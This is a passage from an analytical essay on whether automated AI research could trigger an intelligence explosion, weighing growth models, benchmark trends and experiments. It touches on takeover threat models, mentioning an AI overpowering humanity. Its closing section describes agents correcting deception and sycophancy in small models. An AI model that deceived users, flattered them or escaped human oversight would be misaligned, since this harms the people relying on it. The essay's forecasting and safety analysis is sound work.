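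The best evidence Cunningham and colleagues could find suggests a productivity gain of at most 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would increase research effort by about half, but the threshold requires research effort to double. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over those 16 points to reach it. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because the engineers were estimating their own productivity.

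Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, is more sceptical. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the same model to conclude that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The fourfold survey figure implies a shortfall of less than a factor of two. Naam's result requires a gain of only 1.5% to 3% per point, which would mean that AI had made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over 16 points, which is plausible. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, cites OpenAI data in which AI use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold.

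So most of the gap between these two estimates could come from how much you trust engineers' opinions of their own productivity. Counting experiments can instead understate productivity, because a researcher with better tools may run fewer but better ones.

The return to research is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues took a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. They also list a newer estimate of tenfold a year for all stages of development. If the tenfold figure is right and research inputs still tripled, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point, below the 9% figure. But companies have recently increased their use of AI in research very quickly, so research inputs may have more than tripled, which would raise the threshold again. Reasonable assumptions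 applied to the current public data can therefore give an answer on either side of 1.

An average over 16 points also hides any change within them. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, because a model that can barely program adds little to research however much it improves. A loop that was too weak on average between 2025 and mid-2026 to keep research speeding up could have been strong enough by the end. Naam argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration, but in November METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported an acceleration at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI.

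The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas look at spending instead of productivity surveys in their November post *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?*. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it costs more than the last. They also estimate a model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

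These findings are compatible, since progress can speed up while becoming more expensive if spending grows quickly enough. The recent acceleration is therefore weaker evidence for a self-sustaining loop, because increased spending may be driving it. But ideas getting harder to find only means that β is above zero, which doesn't rule out acceleration, since β is also above zero in the table's accelerating case. Spending is also an awkward measure of effort, because the price of computing power falls quickly while researchers' pay does not. The same budget could buy very different amounts of research in different years.

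Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that AI tools are making research much easier and expects at least a year of rapid progress, but he doesn't think this will lead to a fast takeoff.

### What changes if AI does all the research

Naam writes that even fully autonomous AI researchers would not make diminishing returns disappear. That is true, but full automation would also make each better model speed up research more, because it would speed up nearly all of the work rather than only the part AI does when people do most of it.

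The paper behind Naam's estimate offers a way to see how much difference this makes. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in research effort from one more point of capability equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number they put at 0.15 to 0.3. That number compares quality with quantity: one more point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but different values give these results:

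| Share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers | Strength of the loop (1 is the threshold) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 to 2.0 |

At a share of 10%, the loop is five to ten times too weak, which is the shortfall Naam reports. If the share rose to 100% and nothing else changed, the loop would be at or above the threshold. So a weak loop today is poor evidence about what would happen after full automation. The calculation is rough because it assumes a return to research of 1, and the range of 0.15 to 0.3 comes from a 2023 study of older models. It also leaves out the possibility that research will always need a lot of spending on experiments, which would keep the share well below 100%.

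Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also examine the return to research, but they assume AI can do all of it, which removes the complication of human researchers. They ask whether each doubling of effort would then more than double the efficiency of software, which would be a return above 1. They think the limited evidence leans towards yes, and that a runaway loop is therefore a real possibility.

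Their evidence is quite different from Naam's. The most direct estimates of the return to research come from a 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, which covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and two older kinds of problem-solving software. In most of these areas, doubling the research effort more than doubled efficiency. But the data cover only about ten years for computer vision and four for reinforcement learning, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn that the estimates have serious methodological problems. Language models also handle a much wider range of tasks than any of these programs, so the return to research on them might be higher or lower.

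*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a newer estimate, separates two kinds of progress that the simple model combines. Gains in capability let AI do a larger share of research tasks, while gains in efficiency let it do more work with the same computing power on tasks it has already taken over. With computing power and human labour fixed, an explosion needs both, because an AI that only gets more capable has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, and one that only gets more efficient is still limited by the tasks it can't do.

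Tadepalli finds that capability has probably been rising fast enough, while efficiency is close to the threshold. Across many simulations with different plausible inputs, an explosion occurs in 49%. The actual chance may not be exactly 49%, because the simulations all use the same model, which could be wrong. More usefully, Tadepalli finds that uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. Public data on this rate are poor. For the closely related growth in software efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold.

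These writers therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. Naam mostly measures a loop in which people still do much of the work, while Eth and Davidson imagine one in which people do none of it. Their data also cover different software and different years. A reader could accept both Naam's figure for 2026 and Eth and Davidson's conclusion about full automation without contradiction.

### Can more thinking replace more computing power?

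AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If AI suddenly supplied a million extra researchers, the number of chips available for experiments would not change.

How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. Enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments if σ is above 1, but not if σ is below 1. The table shows how much total research effort rises when labour rises and computing power is fixed, assuming both start out equally important.

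| Rise in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 2 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| 1 million times | 2 times | 1,000 times | 250,000 times |

At σ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers can only double the research. This limit can turn the growth model's acceleration into a slowdown. The accelerating case from before had λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, so λ − β was 0.3. If σ is 1, half the benefit of extra AI labour disappears, and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. If σ is 0.5, research effort soon stops rising, and each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last. Progress keeps accelerating only if σ is above 1.

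Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). They collected data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how the mix of researchers and chips changed as their relative prices changed. If a company shifts its mix heavily toward chips when chips get cheaper, the two are probably good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the basic version, labour could replace computing power fairly easily. It could not in the other version, which assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

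The two versions differ on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. Better software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. If small models are enough, doubling efficiency lets researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips, and the bottleneck largely disappears. If an idea has to work at the size of the newest model before anyone can trust it, experiments grow as fast as efficiency improves, so each one takes as much compute as before and the bottleneck stays.

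A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues offers some evidence for the pessimistic answer. It found that improvements in algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case of what this could mean, in which the available computing power limits how much software improvements can help. Once AI researchers reached that limit, further ideas would add nothing until someone built more data centres. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found improvements that suit large models because they were building large models. If chips became scarce, developers would look for other kinds.

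Revenue offers another way round the bottleneck, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and three economists, derives the conditions under which this economic loop and the research loop together produce explosive growth. They can do so even if neither would alone. The combined loop is slower, though, because it involves factories and power stations, and investors may eventually be unable to pay for the next round.

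Extra labour may also add less than the number of researchers suggests. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* argues that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. In the October post, Naam replies that large groups of AI agents are much better at solving many problems quickly than at solving harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gain on hard problems from adding agents shrinks rapidly as their number grows, and may stop.

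In the growth model, this is an argument that λ is low when the extra effort comes from copies of one model. It makes sense that a thousand copies with the same training would often have the same idea. But λ may not be low for better models, and in a self-improving loop the researchers get better as well as more numerous. Naam also says there is less experimental data than he would like. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which was certainly hard, but nobody has shown how far 100 agents would have got.

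### Is AI research like mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues from AI's progress in mathematics instead of a growth model. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, he points out that AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. In the passages that Smith quotes, Patel says that wherever people can check the answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice, it has gone from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years. He thinks AI research has the same properties and rewards the same persistence and ability to combine ideas from neighbouring fields. He adds that AI already works at about ten times human speed.

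The comparison is a good reason to expect AI to become much better at AI research, but a weaker reason to expect research to keep speeding up. Computers can check a formal proof quickly, but checking a new way to train a model means training one. If a researcher spends half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments, thinking ten times as fast makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast. Luuk argues against a fast takeoff because of how long tests take, but accepts that trial and error can be much faster in purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, but its larger experiments can still take weeks.

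Patel also says that AI is good at picking "low-hanging fruit", the easy improvements that people have missed. This could produce a burst of progress that slows once those improvements run out. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts "growth spurts" and give two causes. First, some parts of a system are near a natural limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, that share can at most double. Second, AI may speed up only some parts of the work. If training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half.

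Later in November, Patel (2026) answered several objections in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One came from Cindy Wu, a commenter on X, who said that you can't improve a score until you have defined one. In her view, turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't cheat is most of the work of building general intelligence.

Patel replies that good measures already exist. Pretraining loss is easy to calculate and has guided progress for years. Tests that don't depend on any particular method include how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, and whether a model trained only on pre-1700 texts could work out general relativity.

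The video-game test is clever because developers can keep making new games, and it measures learning instead of knowledge. The relativity test is much less useful for practice because there is only one general relativity, so a model can't attempt thousands of similar problems. Einstein also relied on physics from well after 1700. Pretraining loss is the most practical measure, but Wu's worry still applies, because a model can get better at predicting text without improving as much at running a long project.

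A related objection is that AI might get very good at improving scores without becoming more capable in general. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, "narrow" capabilities, the ones useful for improving algorithms, feed back into research, but "broad" capabilities don't. The feedback loop can then accelerate while AI's usefulness elsewhere rises slowly. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

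Patel answers that learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it also worked for writing and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and these models now help in many other fields. He accepts that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, and he expects automated research to fit that much progress into one year.

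These examples count against a strict separation between narrow and broad capabilities. But they are the successes people remember, and human researchers chose them from many methods that worked on only one task. An automated researcher rewarded for improving a score might be worse at picking methods that work broadly. If overpowering humanity requires broad abilities, a defender needs Patel to be right about this as well as about the speed of research.

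The rest of Wu's objection is about data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Patel says the data improved mainly because of better ways to filter text and generate artificial text, which are jobs for machine-learning researchers, not experts in law or medicine. An AI that could do machine-learning research could take over those jobs, so data would not necessarily be a bottleneck.

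That is a fair answer for pretraining, although Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering gives a one-time gain. It applies less well to later training, where a model practises tasks and developers have to decide what counts as success. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might help design that practice too, but people are only beginning to learn how to do this well. For a task such as managing a company for a year, each attempt would take a long time to judge, even with more chips.

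## Measurement: is capability one thing, and how fast is it rising?

Growth models represent AI capability as a number that can double. Pinker and Brock object that intelligence is not a quantity, and if they are right, a graph of rising AI capability may have no meaningful vertical axis. Their objection is a good reason to distrust statements about how many times smarter one model is than another, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI is improving at most things at once, because models' scores on very different tests rise together. The three best-known measures (time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and pretraining loss) all show progress, but they differ on when it sped up, and none shows where it will end.

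### Amounts and rankings

Brock relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it consist of smaller amounts. Length qualifies, since two metres is one metre plus one metre. Nobody has shown this for intelligence. An IQ score gives a person's distance from the average of a reference group, so it ranks people without measuring an amount. Someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which of them scratches which. The steps on that scale are unequal, since corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

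This is a sound criticism of some well-known claims about AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, then extrapolated the trend to artificial general intelligence by 2027. Both claims depend on a scale where equal steps represent equal increases in capability.

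The capability-growth claim requires only a ranking of AI systems, not a measure of how far apart they are. Diamond scratches topaz whether or not anyone knows how much harder it is, and an AI that could out-plan its opponents and break into their networks would be dangerous even if nobody could say how many times more intelligent it was. The lack of a consistent ranking would be a bigger problem for the claim. If each new model gained some abilities and lost others, "more capable" would mean very little. Psychologists have a method for testing whether this happens.

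### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well on one mental test usually did well on the others. He inferred that the tests had something in common, which psychologists now call the general factor, or *g*. Researchers usually find such a factor with factor analysis, which starts from the correlations between every pair of tests and looks for a few hidden variables that would produce them.

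Suppose many people take six tests, and scores on any two of them have a correlation of 0.49. A single hidden factor would explain this if each test had a correlation of 0.7 with the factor, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The factor would then account for 49% of the variance (the spread in scores) on each test, because that share is the square of the test's correlation with the factor. The other 51% would come from luck and from abilities that only one test needs.

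Real human data look much like this. The general factor usually accounts for about 40 to 50% of the variance in a broad set of mental tests, so people can still be good at some things and bad at others, which is how Pinker describes any intelligent system. But large gaps between someone's general ability and their score on a particular test are rare. In the example, if scores follow a bell curve, someone in about the top 2% on the general factor has only a 2.5% chance of scoring below average on any particular test.

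Alexander cites studies that found similar factors in rats, primates and birds. In the primate study, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compared 62 species on five measures, including tool use and deception, and found that one component accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variance. They counted published reports of each behaviour and adjusted for how much research each species had received, but the result still depends partly on what field researchers noticed and wrote up.

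The pattern is stronger in AI models. In 2024 the computer scientists Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed the benchmark scores of dozens of language models and found that one component accounted for about 80% of the variance. That is a large share, even though this figure and the primate one come from principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis that tends to give higher numbers. In the six-test example, it would give about 58%, while factor analysis gives 49%.

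The general factor doesn't prove that AI models have a single thing called intelligence. Newer language models tend to be larger and to have more training of every kind, so their scores could rise together even if translation and mathematics relied on completely separate mechanisms. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children aged 4 to 16 because both increase with age. The general factor does show that whatever developers have been doing to improve models has improved many abilities together, which matters more for the capability-growth claim. Alexander adds that models often get better at skills nobody specifically trained, such as writing sonnets and forecasting politics. If so, that is better evidence for a common cause than the correlations are.

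The general factor also can't reveal an ability that no model has. If every model scores zero on a task, there is no variance to explain, so the task drops out of the analysis. In November 2026 METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A critic could accept the 80% figure and still believe that AI lacks an ability that a takeover requires.

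### Time horizons

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. To set each task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve puts the model's chance of success at 50%.

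Suppose a model succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. It will succeed on 33% of eight-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is four hours, and its 80% time horizon is one hour.

The hours in a time horizon are how long a person would need for the task, and AI usually finishes several times faster. That person is new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, so a regular employee might do the same task in much less time. A time horizon is also only an average. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

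*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR originally estimated that it had doubled every seven months since 2019.

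| METR's estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, old tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| January 2026, revised tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The second and third rows show how much the choice of tasks matters. When METR (2026) revised the set in January, the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, so the trend became steeper although the models were the same. The table therefore isn't good evidence that progress sped up in January 2026 and slowed down again by November. The gap between seven months and roughly three or four is large enough to take more seriously.

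An independent check supports this. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It wouldn't affect the doubling time, because multiplying every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the slope of the trend. An error that grows with task length would. This could happen if METR hired better people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test it.

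In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian found a problem closer to Brock's. He examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that goes from 2 minutes to 30 gains almost four doublings with little real improvement, so some of the trend's early growth is probably less impressive than it looks. But above 30 minutes, he found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, so the objection applies less to recent models, whose horizons are measured in hours.

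### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor way to follow progress for long. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that a benchmark can't distinguish between models of different ability if they all score 0% or all score 100%. Models now pass through the useful range quickly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI lists scores of 35% for Claude 2, from July 2023, and 87% for Grok 4, from July 2025.

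The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining many benchmarks. In the method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, each model has one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark has a number for its difficulty, D. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%.

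Models tested on more than one benchmark connect the benchmarks to each other. Suppose a weak model scores 50% on an easy test, a middling model scores 90% on the easy test and 20% on a hard one, and a strong model scores 80% on the hard test. If a is 1 for both tests, the formula puts the middling model 2.2 units above the weak one and the strong model 2.8 above the middling one. The strong model is therefore 5 units above the weak one, although the two never took the same test. Epoch then rescales the numbers to make them easier to read.

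The index is built on the assumption that capability is one number, so it can't be evidence that capability is one thing. Brock's complaint about scales also applies, because the formula makes equal steps mean equal changes in the odds of a correct answer. That is a reasonable convention rather than a finding about intelligence.

When Epoch AI examined whether progress had sped up, three of its four measures showed that it had. The acceleration began around the time developers started training models to reason at length, using much more reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) and giving models more computing power to answer with. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed only steady progress. That benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on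 working under such restrictions. If so, the faster progress partly reflects where developers directed their effort and may not extend to every ability.

### Pretraining loss

Unlike both of those measures, pretraining loss doesn't depend on somebody writing good tasks, because it only measures how well a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. You show the model the beginning of a passage, look up the probability it gave to the word (strictly, the token) that comes next, and take the negative logarithm. You then average the results over the whole text. If a model gives three correct words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, its loss is the average of 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, or 1.07. A perfect predictor would score zero, but nobody can build one, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable.

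OpenAI's chief scientist thinks this measure is central. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that models gain intelligence by learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge amount of data, and that most other techniques in modern AI harness that intelligence. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) To support a proposal for shared safety standards, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

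In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

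A loss that falls seven times faster doesn't mean that capability is rising seven times faster, because nobody has a reliable conversion between the two. In a discussion that Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Models with similar loss can also differ in capability. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining.

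Loss greatly understated progress between 2023 and 2025, and it may now be overstating it. Loss shows a break in 2026 that does not appear in the Epoch index or METR's own index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis that METR researchers published in December to explain the mismatch. The hypothesis is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more output, such as lengthy reasoning before an answer, so a model could improve sharply at prediction without an equally sharp improvement in its finished work.

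The break might also have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, loss fell steeply because OpenAI cleared a backlog and then did a few rounds of training with computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the leading explanation. A backlog eventually runs out, so the explanation will look much worse if loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027.

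The measurement also has weaknesses. According to Mowshowitz, Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the scores unless someone corrects for it. Because the sample consists of code, a company could lower its model's loss by training on more code. Mowshowitz doubts that the overall shape is an artefact, and it would be odd if these problems produced a sudden improvement in 2026, years after OpenAI changed the tokens. Still, the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the figure of seven.

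Comparing companies is harder still. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. But loss depends on the data a model has seen, so Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, decided they couldn't use it to compare models trained on different data and used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead.

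### Narrow tasks, worn-out tests and rising costs

Critics often object that time horizons come from narrow, well-specified tasks, and METR agrees. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them, while most jobs involve other people and vague goals. AI did worse on METR's messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

METR replies that other fields show similar exponential trends, starting from different levels. If this holds, it is a strong reply, because a lower level then only means a delay. For example, if AI's time horizon in some messy kind of work is 32 times shorter than in software, that work is five doublings behind, or 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

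This works only if the gap stays constant, and Naam thinks it is growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trends predict. Four months is a short period, and part of the gap may come from the projections, which aren't direct measurements. But if the gap keeps widening, the trend in software will be a poor guide to the abilities that matter most for the doom argument.

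Part of the objection about saturated benchmarks is that their estimates become imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model had succeeded on most of the tasks, and few long ones were left that it might fail. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

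A model that gets nearly everything on a test right could be slightly above the test's level or far above it, so critics can't treat scores that level off near 100% as evidence that capability has stopped rising. The usual remedy is to add harder tasks, as METR did in November, but these are slow and expensive to make, and METR often has to estimate how long a person would take to do them. A defender who relies on the latest time horizon should therefore give a wide range. Combining benchmarks helps only while some of them remain hard. Pretraining loss doesn't saturate in the same way, but it is a less direct measure of useful work.

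The objection about rising spending is more serious, because it concerns whether the trend can last. One version is about training and the other is about running costs. The post *METR Time Horizons* makes the first. It accepts that growth since 2024 has been about tenfold a year but expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies have been increasing their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly from a low base and can't do this for long. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the computing power for training and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows threefold. Its share will be 3% after one year, 11% after two and 37% after three. In the fourth year it would exceed the total, so its growth has to slow.

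The METR update in November showed no slowdown yet. A slowdown may still come, but it would delay the trend rather than end it. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would go from tasks of one working week to tasks of one working year (about 2,000 hours) in 20 months, around the middle of 2028. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would take until early 2030.

The other version of the objection is that newer models succeed on longer tasks only because companies spend much more on running them. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* rejects this, and a comment on it proposes checking whether running costs double faster than time horizons. Suppose one model does a one-hour task for $10 and its successor does a two-hour task for $15. The cost per hour of human work has fallen from $10 to $7.50, so the longer horizon is a real improvement.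 If the second task had cost $40, the cost per hour would have doubled, and a few more steps like that would make the AI more expensive than a person. The check can't settle the first version of the objection, since a model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to train.

### Where does the curve flatten?

Even a perfect measurement of past growth wouldn't show how far growth will go. Critics often point out that exponential growth never lasts and usually turns into an S-curve, or sigmoid, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander calls this an annoying talking point. He accepts that AI progress will level off eventually, but he told Pinker he thinks nobody has a compelling reason to say where.

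A simple calculation supports him. Start with a quantity of 1 that initially doubles each period, and let it approach a ceiling K along a standard S-curve. After t periods its size is

K / (1 + (K − 1)/2^t)

| Periods | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

One ceiling is ten times higher than the other, but after three periods the two curves differ by only about 6%. Errors in time horizons are far larger. A single measurement that could be wrong by a factor of two can't distinguish an S-curve from endless growth until the S-curve has reached half its ceiling. A long series of measurements can distinguish them sooner, because the growth rate starts to fall before that point, but researchers then have to tell a real slowdown from a change in the tasks or a few disappointing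 models. METR gives the same reason for not fitting an S-curve to its data. It had seen no sign of slowing, and when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in them produce very different ceilings.

The table is no more helpful to a defender who wants to assume a high ceiling. Suppose the dangerous level is 300. Growth reaches it after 8.2 periods without a ceiling, after 8.7 with a ceiling of 1,000, and never with a ceiling of 100. Unless the ceiling is just above the dangerous level, it either prevents the danger completely or hardly delays it. So the height of the ceiling is extremely important, but the first few periods of growth provide almost no evidence about it.

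Real progress also doesn't have to follow a single S-curve. OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years to late 2025, which could reasonably be called a plateau. But as Mowshowitz notes, the company's models improved a great deal in those years through later training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining loss then started falling again.

New methods don't always arrive in time to keep a trend going, as the airspeed record shows. But a critic who expects AI to level off soon needs evidence beyond the curve itself, such as a chip shortage that companies can't relieve, or abilities that have barely improved under any method.

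## Experiments: do test scores carry over to research and real work?

Rising scores support the capability-growth claim only if models that score higher can also do more outside the tests. If developers have mainly learned to train models for the kinds of tasks found in tests, time horizons could keep doubling without AI getting any closer to running a research programme or outwitting an opponent.

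Experiments from 2026 suggest that some of the progress on tests carries over to research and real work. AI agents can now do nearly all the engineering in AI research without help, and they can come up with better ideas than people do when they can measure their results easily and try many times. They are much worse at judging which ideas are worth pursuing and whether the results are any good. But most of these experiments are small, and several tested models that are already out of date.

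### Research with a score to improve

The best results for AI come from research on alignment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to correct ten faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. For up to 48 hours, each agent would propose a training method, train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, receive a score and try again. The score was the fraction of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one that the method closed. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

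For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 proposals covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. It also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the agents had done more than learn to pass particular tests.

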